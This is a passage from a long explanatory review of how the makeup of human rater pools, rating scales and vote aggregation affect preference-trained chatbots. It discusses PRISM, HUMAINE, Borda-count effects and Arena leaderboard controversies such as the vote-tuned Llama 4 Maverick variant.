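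HUMAINE sends each message to both models, so the comparison within each conversation is fair, but younger and older people may still ask about different subjects. The statistical model adjusts for age, ethnicity and politics, but not for topic. Petrova and colleagues had an AI model label every conversation by subject (health was the most common, at 12.9%), but they used the labels only to describe the data. Anyone could use the public dataset to check whether younger people still prefer Magistral Medium more than older people do when the subject is the same.

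The same uncertainty affects comparisons between whole datasets. OpenAI's GPT models did worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, and some small open models did better. PRISM's participants came from more varied backgrounds, but they also asked more about values and controversies and less about programming.

The Community Alignment survey avoids the problem by giving everyone the same questions and answers. Its main remaining weakness on this point is that an answer may sound warmer or stiffer in one language than another, since professional translators put the text into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

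A company choosing a model for retired people wants the one that handles their questions well, whatever the reason. But if it is deciding who should rate a fixed set of answers, only differences in taste matter, and PRISM's and HUMAINE's rankings don't fully separate those from other differences.

### When the answers are too similar

Raters can also appear to agree because they weren't shown the answers they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate answers are secular and one is more kindly worded, most religious and non-religious raters will choose the kinder one. The two groups' labels will agree strongly, and the reward model will learn nothing about religion.

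To find out how often this happens, the researchers used two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One sets religion and tradition against secular reasoning, and the other sets economic and physical security ("survival") against individual self-expression. They asked 21 models the survey's everyday questions, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Developers usually collect candidate answers by sampling a model several times. On average, a set of four answers collected this way included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one that favoured security 30% of the time. When the researchers instead asked for four answers at once "that represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60% and 53%.

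They then tested whether a model could learn each of the four values from the two kinds of answer set. With ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, training hardly moved a model towards the chosen value. With deliberately varied answers, the trained models usually beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge chose the preferred answers for training and also scored the results, so the experiment shows what preference labels can teach a model, not what any real group wants. That is enough to address the question of hidden disagreement, because the judge applied one value consistently and the ordinary answers still differed little on that value.

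The survey of people is harder to interpret. Participants chose among four answers, of which one was balanced, two favoured opposite ends of a contrast in values, and one was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama. In every country, preferences clustered around the balanced position, but substantial numbers of people leaned towards each combination of values. The 21 models' English answers were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as secular and self-expressive as the models' lowest scores.

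Some of that variety among people is probably due to chance. Each person saw about seven questions on each contrast, and the main analysis dropped any question on which they chose the Llama answer. If someone answered seven questions by picking at random among the other three answers, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their average would fall below 0.3 or above 0.7 about a quarter of the time, and they would wrongly seem to have a clear leaning. The models' scores average far more answers, so they vary less by chance. Chance doesn't explain why the models all lean the same way while people centre on the middle, so the models do seem to leave out some common preferences. The prepared answers also differed from each other more than ordinary candidate answers do, so the results show that people can disagree about everyday questions, but not how often users meet an answer they would object to.

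### Toxicity and safety

Researchers who study offensive content noticed differences between groups of raters before chatbots became popular. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of American raters label the same online comments, many of which mentioned Black or LGBTQ people. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. The raters judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion, and whether it attacked someone's identity.

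A rater's identity was a statistically significant factor in labels related to identity, though that doesn't mean the difference was large. Every pool judged the same comments, so a difference in topics can't be the reason. The researchers argue that lived experience is a kind of expertise, because members of a group may recognize insults that outsiders miss, or know that a phrase which sounds hostile to outsiders is harmless. All the raters had passed a test that required 75% agreement with prepared answers. The test left out ambiguous comments about the two groups, so as not to teach raters the "right" view of them, but it may still have removed people with unusual standards.

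DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, contains chatbot conversations rather than online comments. Several raters judged the safety of each conversation, and the dataset records their demographics. Xu and colleagues cite it as an example of deliberately recruiting a wide range of people to collect different opinions about AI safety. As with the comments Goyal and colleagues used, raters judged the same material, so differences in their ratings can't come from choosing different topics. However, safety is only a small part of what makes an answer good.

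Free conversation is a poor way to collect such labels. When HUMAINE's participants compared two models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the results were ties, compared with 10% when they picked an overall winner. A conversation about a recipe, for example, usually gives people no reason to call one model safer than the other.

In later work on sexist tweets, some groups of raters differed greatly, but demographics explained little of the variation in labels. According to *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), compared with a White rater, a Black rater had 5.5 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist, and a Latino rater had 0.46 times the odds. Gender and age made no significant difference. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, leaving 8% for raters' demographics and everything else.

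Both findings can be true because an odds ratio changes the probability most in borderline cases. If a White rater has a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black rater, whose odds are 5.5 times as high, has an 85% chance. For a plainly harmless tweet that a White rater has a 1% chance of calling sexist, a Black rater's chance is only about 5%. A developer could therefore let almost anyone label the obvious cases, but the choice of raters for borderline cases can determine what a safety filter removes.

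### Groups that hardly differ

There is some evidence that demographic groups have much the same preferences on everyday advice. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected opinions on 2,262 dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot. In one, a manager terrified of layoffs asks whether to admit it to an equally frightened team, and 90% of raters advised hiding the fear. Ten raters from a pool of 550 judged each dilemma by choosing between two fixed courses of action, one of which always showed more of a particular trait, such as empathy. The table shows how often raters in each group preferred the action that showed more of the trait.

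| Trait | US | England | Other countries | Lowest and highest age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 42% | 41% and 47% |
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 46% | 48% and 51% |
| Emotion regulation | 46% | 50% | 48% | 46% and 51% |
| Impulsiveness | 41% | 43% | 43% | 41% and 43% |

Men and women differed by at most two percentage points on any trait, and Taubenfeld and colleagues conclude that preferences are fairly stable across the groups they recorded. The study is a useful comparison with HUMAINE because all its participants faced the same kinds of dilemma and its researchers don't sell demographic recruitment.

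Groups with similar averages could still disagree about individual dilemmas. If Americans preferred the empathetic action 70% of the time in one dilemma and 20% in another, and the English did the reverse, both groups would average 45%. Comparing the groups on each dilemma would show whether this happened, but each dilemma had only ten raters, so there were too few from any one group. The raters were also mostly American and British, so the study can't show much about countries whose cultures differ more. They judged what a user should do, so the results don't cover the tone or length of a chatbot's reply.

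The three results on age are compatible. Younger and older people may agree on most practical advice and on which tweets are sexist, but prefer different styles of conversation or ask a chatbot different questions.

### Variation within groups

A difference between two groups can change the result of a vote even when a rater's group does little to predict their choice. Suppose 60% of older raters and 45% of younger raters prefer a formal answer to a chatty one. Two older raters picked at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 49% for an older and a younger rater. If the groups are the same size, age accounts for only about 2% of the variation in individual choices.

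Even so, the mix of ages can decide which answer the pool prefers. A pool with equal numbers of each group prefers the formal answer by 52.5% to 47.5%, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.10 higher than the other answer's. If 80% of the raters are young, the formal answer gets only 48% and its reward is 0.08 lower. A developer who wants the majority view of all its users has good reason to care about the mix, even though knowing a rater's age barely helps predict which answer that rater will choose.

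Real data seem to follow this pattern of small gaps between groups and wide variation within them. Kirk and colleagues describe the differences in average scores between PRISM's groups as very minor, while individuals who scored the same answer were 35 points apart. Participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, but their ratings for whether a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and were spread across the whole scale. Zhang and colleagues report wide variation within each of their five countries and put much less emphasis on gaps between countries. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites 2023 research finding that individual raters often differ more than demographic groups do.

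Some of the variation between individuals is inconsistency rather than taste, and telling the two apart requires many labels from each person. HUMAINE collected about one comparison per participant, so it can't show whether anyone's preference is stable. The Community Alignment dataset is better suited because half of its raters made at least 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

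### When quotas help

Xu and colleagues recommend that developers recruit raters much as pollsters recruit respondents, by defining the target population, setting quotas for groups and weighting the results to correct imbalances. This approach makes most sense when the developer wants to know what share of the population prefers an answer and already has evidence that the groups differ. Age in HUMAINE is a reasonable example of such a difference. Quotas also make sense when an answer concerns a particular group, as in Goyal and colleagues' comments, because members may know things that outsiders don't.

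Kirk and colleagues simulated having 100 Americans from PRISM choose a model for everyone. They took the model the group rated highest on average and checked how other Americans had scored it. A mixed group of 100 generally chose a better model for the population than 100 men did. But 100 White participants chose a better model for the population as a whole than the mixed group did, and a worse one for people who weren't White. A pool can look good on an overall average because it serves the majority well. These results may partly reflect the different topics people chose, and they concern choosing between finished models rather than training on each group's labels.

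The size of the rater group mattered as well as its composition. Mixed groups of 10 or 20 were more likely to choose a poor model than mixed groups of 100, so filling each demographic quota with one or two people achieves little. Even the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of the American conversations in which it appeared, usually against three others, so no choice of raters would have found a model that most people liked best.

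Setting a separate quota for each trait works poorly when combinations of traits affect ratings. HUMAINE measured how often different groups called two answers a tie. In Britain, almost half of the variation in tie rates across combinations of ethnicity and party came from effects that neither trait predicted on its own. This estimate is uncertain because some combinations were rare (only 26 comparisons came from Black supporters of Reform UK). Because of that rarity, a pool could meet separate quotas for Black raters and Reform supporters without including anyone who is both.

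People who sign up for paid online work may also differ from others of the same age and ethnicity. A 70-year-old on Prolific is probably more comfortable with computers than most 70-year-olds. Census weights can correct the share of older people in the data, but they can't correct for this kind of difference.

Demographic categories are least useful as a substitute for asking raters what they prefer. A developer who wants to know how to answer a grieving user would probably learn more by asking raters about their faith than by balancing the rater pool by age and nationality. The developer would learn even more by having raters compare a religious answer with a secular one.

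## Do differences between raters carry over into the trained model?

Suppose a rater pool is 80% lay people and 20% doctors, and they compare two answers to a question about a rash. Answer A is reassuring and easy to follow, while answer B is drier and more thorough. Lay raters choose A 70% of the time, and doctors choose it 20% of the time. If everyone supplies the same number of labels, 60% of the labels favor A (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2).

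Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 60% support gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's, so training pushes the chatbot towards A even though doctors prefer B four to one. The doctors' labels alone would have made A's reward 1.39 lower than B's, while the lay raters' labels alone would have made it 0.85 higher. Combining the two therefore reduces A's lead but doesn't remove it. To produce a tie, doctors would have to supply 40% of the labels, or the developer would have to count each of their labels about 2.7 times.

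Favoring A is a mistake if A leaves out a warning sign, but not if both answers are medically sound and the doctors just dislike A's chatty tone. The reward model can't distinguish these cases because its training data doesn't record who chose which answer.

### Hidden differences and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity or instructions. The researchers prove that, under idealised conditions, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins when raters compare it equally often with every other answer.

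The Borda count favours the majority's choice when there are two answers, but may not when there are three or more. For example, if 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins even though most raters prefer A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
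| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, but the best-fitting rewards put B about 0.30 above A. This happens because all raters prefer B to C, while those who prefer B to A also rank A below C.

This may or may not be better for users. Suppose A is worth 10 points to the majority and nothing to the minority, while B is worth 9 and 10. B has the higher average benefit, 9.4 against 6. But if B is worth only 1 point to the majority and 2 to the minority, its average is 1.4 and A is much better. Raters could give the same labels in both cases, because a label records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

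The paper's example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points, but 80% of the labels would favor leaving it out.

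The Borda count tends to give too little weight to strong preferences. This hurts the low-income students, but the researchers point out that it could also protect users from a small group with extreme demands. The learned ranking generally matches average benefit when raters' differences amount to random noise that affects every answer alike, but it may not when groups disagree about particular answers.

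Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three answers, A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B. B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A first with 60%. A contractor who sees a handful of comparisons could hardly plan this, but an organised group of voters on a public site might.

The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. In practice, raters see only a few answers to each question, and the reward model has to generalise from similar questions. The Borda count is therefore best read as a guide to the direction in which a mixed pool of raters shifts the model.

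### Testing one pool's preferences on another

If different pools of raters have mostly the same preferences, it matters less which pool a developer hires. A second group of InstructGPT raters provided some early evidence of such agreement, as they broadly shared the original team's preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the reward model more directly by splitting their raters into five groups, training reward models on the labels of four groups, and using those models to predict the fifth group's choices.

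The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so about seven eighths of the models' advantage over guessing carried over to new raters. The models had evidently learned mostly preferences that were common in the team, rather than individual raters' quirks.

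Similar recruitment limits this result even more than the earlier one, because all five groups came from the same screened team. If each group had a similar mix of nationalities and ages, the training labels and the test labels would have contained the same mix, so the test couldn't have detected a preference that varies with nationality or age. Training on the Filipino raters and predicting the Americans' choices would have been a harder test, though a team of 40 was probably too small for it. Ouyang and colleagues say that more work is needed on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

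### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings and compared the results. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five answers to gender-related prompts and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, stereotyped, and helpful. The participants gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompts and answers. The answers came from an "uncensored" model without the usual safety training, which was sometimes given instructions, such as answering as someone who believes in patriarchy.

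All participants rated items from the same set, so the groups' ratings couldn't differ just because they had asked different questions. Men were somewhat less likely than women to call an answer toxic. Conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberal participants did, and Black participants gave higher ratings than White participants did.

For each contrast, the researchers then took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and used direct preference optimisation to train separate versions of seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether each was emotionally aware. The table shows the differences, pooled across the seven models.

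| Groups compared | Quality | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant. Training on one group's ratings of a quality had no clear effect on the other quality. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

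A difference of 0.049 means the judge found about five more answers in every hundred emotionally aware. Few users would notice this in their own conversations, but it would affect a great many answers from a chatbot with millions of users. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by 0.083, so the gap between liberal and conservative raters is more than half as large as the improvement from training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between women and men. These comparisons are rough, because the groups' datasets were smaller than the full one, but they suggest that a developer who wants less toxic answers would get most of the benefit from ratings by either men or women, while the choice of raters could matter quite a lot for emotional awareness.

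It is less certain that the effects would hold for other members of these groups. Only 138 participants were Black, and at five answers each they supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality. All seven models learned from the same people's labels, so if those 138 people were unusual, that would affect every model. Pooling the models makes the estimate more precise for these raters but can't show what another 138 would have produced. Comparing models trained on two randomly chosen groups of the same size would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

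The AI judge is another weakness. It agreed with two human experts about 85% of the time on 50 answers, which is reasonable overall. But conservatives and liberals may have different ideas of what an emotionally aware answer looks like, and a model that learned the conservatives' idea would score badly if the judge applied the liberals'. The scores show that the models behave differently, but they are weak evidence that liberal or White raters teach emotional awareness better. Each group could judge the models trained on its own ratings and on the other group's, which would show whether training produced the kind of answers its members wanted.

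Noisier ratings from one group could also weaken what a model learns. This probably doesn't explain the difference between men and women, because men agreed with each other about toxicity as much as women did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 for both groups).

### Rating scales and disagreement

Ali and colleagues also prepared the same toxicity ratings in several ways before training. The table shows how much training on each version lowered toxicity compared with the untrained models.

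| Scale | Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Three points | Keep every rating | −0.225 |
| Two points, neutral ratings dropped | Keep every rating | −0.198 |
| Five points | Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Five points | Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Five points | Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Five points | Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

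Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on two-point ratings. This is plausible, since "strongly agree" gives a model more information than "agree". But the researchers made the shorter scales by merging five-point ratings, and they dropped the neutral ratings from the two-point version. People who see only two options might choose differently, so the experiment doesn't show exactly what would happen if a developer used a two-point scale.

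Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, because each answer had 3.1 raters on average and a majority vote reduces their ratings to one. The poor result for unanimous answers is even harder to interpret, because raters disagreed about 85% of the time and requiring unanimity therefore discarded most of the answers.

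Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both leave one rating per answer, and averaging still lowered toxicity much more. If three raters give an answer 1, 4 and 4, the majority rating is 4 but the average is 3, which preserves some of the first rater's objection. Majority voting also works badly with three raters and five options, because all three may choose different options. The researchers broke such ties at random, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than using one person's rating.

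In this experiment, how the developer combined the ratings affected toxicity more than whether women or men gave them. The gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority was 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings.

Other researchers treat some disagreement as a fault in the data. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a training method that estimates each rater's reliability and gives less weight to labels from those who seem unreliable. On MultiPref, the dataset Jha used to compare crowdworkers with experts, the method identified a reliable majority and a smaller group whose labels it discounted. Several AI judges rated two models trained this way above models trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation.

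Discounting raters makes sense if they were careless. But a method that infers reliability from the labels could misclassify an informed minority as unreliable. In the rash example, lay raters agree with the pool's preferred answer 70% of the time and doctors only 20%. If doctors kept disagreeing with the pool on similar questions, the method might reduce their influence on the questions where the developer most needed it.

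### Whose opinions do trained models reflect?

Researchers have also compared the opinions of finished models with those of the public. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF moved models towards the opinions of liberal, better-off and better-educated people and away from those of older and religious adults. This shift is consistent with raters passing on their own politics, which is how it is often interpreted. But RLHF also involves the developer's instructions and example answers, and comparing models before and after training can't show which of these caused the change.

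*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) cites Ryan and colleagues (2024) on two related risks, that reward models pick up unintended social biases from preference data and that training for an "average" user flattens the variety of people's views.

Yang's study examines seven openly available reward models, which are closer to the raters than chatbots are. It uses 493 questions from American opinion surveys and the responses of 60 demographic groups. Yang gave each reward model every question with each possible response, then converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of survey respondents, so they could be compared with each group's real responses.

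How well a reward model matched people depended mostly on the model. In a parallel test on PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is a perfect match. But when groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the order tended to be similar across models. The average correlation between rankings was 0.67, and it was higher for income groups (0.91) than for ethnic groups (0.30). Three of the seven reward models came from one project, OpenAssistant, so some of this consistency may reflect shared data or methods.

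People from the American South and people with less formal education matched the reward models best. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well. On education and income, this is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues reported for chatbots. The method may explain part of the difference. A reward model that gives similar scores to every response will appear to have evenly divided opinions, so it will match whichever group is most divided, whatever that group believes. Later training could also change a chatbot's opinions in ways you couldn't predict from its reward model. So the older finding of a liberal, educated slant may not hold for every model or at every stage of training.

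Yang also prompted the reward models to favour a particular group's views and found no evidence that this overcame their existing biases. If that holds more widely, a developer can't correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters just by prompting its reward model this way.

### What weakens the raters' influence

A model absorbs opinions from its training text before any rater sees its answers. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, label social media posts and comments for offensiveness, hate speech and similar faults. They focused on cases where a model chose a label that no human rater had chosen. All four models consistently diverged from raters in sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers suspect that the training text is responsible, since models from both families showed the same pattern. But all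 four had also been trained further to follow instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

The example answers that a model learns to imitate may also matter more than the later comparisons. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training and found that this imitation stage generally set those values, and that later training on popular preference datasets rarely changed them much. One likely reason is that the answers in ordinary comparisons seldom express different values, as Zhang and colleagues found. If so, a developer concerned about its chatbot's values should pay at least as much attention to who writes the examples as to who compares the answers, although OpenAI's InstructGPT raters did both.

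*Value Drifts* also reports that models trained on the same preference data with different algorithms ended up with different values. Similarly, Ali and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by only 0.020 using the same ratings.

A weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, like InstructGPT's, can exaggerate a split among raters, while a strong one can reduce it. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either answer about the rash. With the reward gap of 0.41 and a penalty weight of 1, the chatbot with the best balance of reward and penalty writes A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. With a weight of 5, it writes A only 52% of the time. The result also depends on how often the starting model writes A. If it does so only once in 1,000 answers,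 training with a weight of 1 raises this to about 1.5 in 1,000, so the raters' preference is barely noticeable in the chatbot's answers.

Labels can depend on the instructions raters are given as well as on who the raters are. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on labels from Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic, where crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The two sets of labels also covered different conversations, so the instructions may not account for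 the whole difference. The difference is still far larger than any of the gaps between demographic groups in Ali and colleagues' experiment, although the measures aren't directly comparable.

The same researchers showed that a developer can sometimes detect such a conflict without knowing who rated what or why. They trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores with one set of labels and 77% with the other, but only 53% with both sets combined, a sign that something outside the text was affecting the labels.

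Adding labels about other qualities also dilutes the effect of the labels for each quality. When Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings of both toxicity and emotional awareness, the reduction in toxicity was about a third smaller than with toxicity ratings alone. Commercial chatbots learn from many more kinds of data, so one group's view of one quality would probably affect them less than it affected these small models. A preference that raters apply to almost every answer, such as for warmth or caution, is less likely to be diluted, because each new batch of labels may reinforce it.

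## What changes when ordinary users supply the ratings?

A tenant who asks a chatbot for a letter about her deposit knows what she wants, while a hired rater has to guess. She is also one of the chatbot's users, so a developer who learns from her choices doesn't need to recruit a panel that resembles its users.

Users may also know more about the subject than hired raters do. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that people now ask chatbots about so many topics that hired raters may be unfamiliar with some of them. A beekeeper who asks about treating mites can probably judge the answer better than a contractor who has never kept bees.

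The argument is strongest for purpose and taste and weaker for facts, since many people ask a question because they don't know the answer. A tenant who asks about the legal deadline is unlikely to notice if a draft gets it wrong. Cai and Li add that users have no incentive to choose carefully and that the usual checks on hired raters don't work on them. A company can't control what users ask, so it can't easily give them test questions with known answers, and it can't require them to judge the same pair again later.

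### Who votes on Arena

The best-known source of user ratings is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public site that began in 2023 as a research project at Berkeley. Visitors ask a question and vote on two answers without knowing which models wrote them, so a model's reputation can't sway the vote.

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which accounts for the strength of each opponent. Ranking by share of votes won would make a model that met weak opponents look better than it is. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the formula also means that not every model has to meet every other. If A beats B and B beats C, it predicts that A would beat C. The scores work like Elo ratings, so a 100-point lead gives a model an expected score of 64%.

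Arena doesn't recruit its voters. Its home page offers free access to the leading models and suggests projects such as building a website or a game, which probably attracts programmers, people curious about new models and people who don't want to pay for a subscription. In a funding announcement, LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and over 60 million conversations a month. But according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), the site had collected a little over 10 million votes in total by June 2026. If the two figures are comparable, most conversations end without a vote, so the voters have chosen both to use the site and to rate its answers. Their tastes may not match those of people who have never heard of the site.

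Arena also decides which models people compare. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in as many as 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Appearing more often doesn't by itself raise a model's score, but it gives the developer more data about what voters ask and prefer.

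### A version tuned for votes

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), a different version of Maverick ranked second on LMArena at launch. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the first version's comparisons and said that Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had partly disclosed the difference in its launch announcement, which attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" (also quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models.

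The Decoder reports that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its scores for style, the model fell from second place to fifth, so it seems to have received some of its votes because of presentation. The larger fall, from second to 32nd, probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because models ranked next to each other often had nearly equal scores.

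The voters may still have really preferred the experimental version, in which case their votes were sound evidence about a model that the public couldn't download. The more worrying possibility is that people enjoy emoticons and long, tidy answers in a single comparison but would tire of them in daily use, which one vote per conversation can't show.

### The best of 27 tries

Maverick's experimental version was one of many test models on the site. Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million comparisons and identified 27 unreleased Meta models there in the run-up to Llama 4's release, plus another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main site. A developer could test many versions under false names and publish only the score of the one it released.

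Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began investigating after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and their main statistical point doesn't depend on their motives.

Every score includes some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. A developer that tests several versions and keeps the highest score therefore tends to keep a lucky one. Suppose all the versions are equally good, each receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and nobody votes for a tie. Each score then has a standard error of about 6 points. On average, the highest score will be about 4 points too high with 2 versions, 10 points with 10 versions, 13 points with 27 and 14 points with 50.

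LMArena itself estimated a similar advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead raises a model's expected score against an otherwise equal opponent only from 50% to 51.6%. The company adds that the advantage shrinks as new people vote on the released model. If the score is an average over all votes, an 11-point advantage after 3,000 votes would fall to 5.5 points after 6,000 and about 1 point after 30,000.

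Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains in a simulation, but their figures conflict. In their summary, testing ten versions adds about 100 points, while in the detailed account, testing twenty adds about 50. LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. That seems a fair objection to the numbers, but not to the argument that picking the highest of several scores inflates the result.

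The researchers also ran a small experiment on the site, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replies that the margins of error overlap, so nothing suggests a real difference. The difference is noise, but a developer who could discard the lower score would still gain four places from it. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their margins of error also overlap slightly, but some of that gap may be real.

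Real differences between versions matter more than luck because they persist when new votes come in. A developer with 27 versions can find the one whose manner voters like most, and that version will keep its advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. But it helps only if Arena's voters resemble the people who will use the chatbot and judge answers as those people would; otherwise, the developer has chosen a model for the wrong audience.

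The votes and questions are also valuable as training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's and OpenAI's models received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, compared with 29.7% for 83 models combined whose developers publish their weights. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result isn't direct evidence about human votes. It does suggest that a model can learn to suit one site's questions without becoming better in general.

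The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could run them. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for and that its policy has been public since March 2024. It has promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

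### Comparing answers in the middle of a conversation

Users who compare chatbots for fun lose nothing by choosing the worse answer, so their votes might favour showy answers more than the votes of users with a task to finish. For example, someone who asks two chatbots for a funny poem can pick either one without consequence, but someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs one that works.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard that comes closer to ordinary use. People chat with a model of their choice in an app run by Scale, the data-labelling company. The app sometimes offers them a comparison, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, they see one answer from the model they were using and one from another model, with neither model named. They choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues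 from the winning answer.

Style strongly affected which answers people preferred, even at work. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Users also favoured richer formatting and, more surprisingly, answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that slower answers may differ in ways it didn't measure.

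So people who compare chatbots for fun aren't the only ones who prefer long, well-formatted answers. But Showdown can't show how much having work to do affects people's votes, because many of its questions were small talk or general enquiries, only 12.4% involved coding, and the people, models and questions all differed from Arena's. Users also voted before trying either answer, so someone who picked the wrong spreadsheet formula would find out only after Scale had recorded the vote. A direct test would take real questions from one group of people, get answers from two models, and have a random half of the group vote immediately and the other half vote after using the answers.

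Indirect evidence suggests that a person's purpose could matter a lot. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, about how they try out models. The volunteers most often used tasks from their own work, so for them testing a chatbot overlapped with working with it. When asked what they looked for, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted their workflow.

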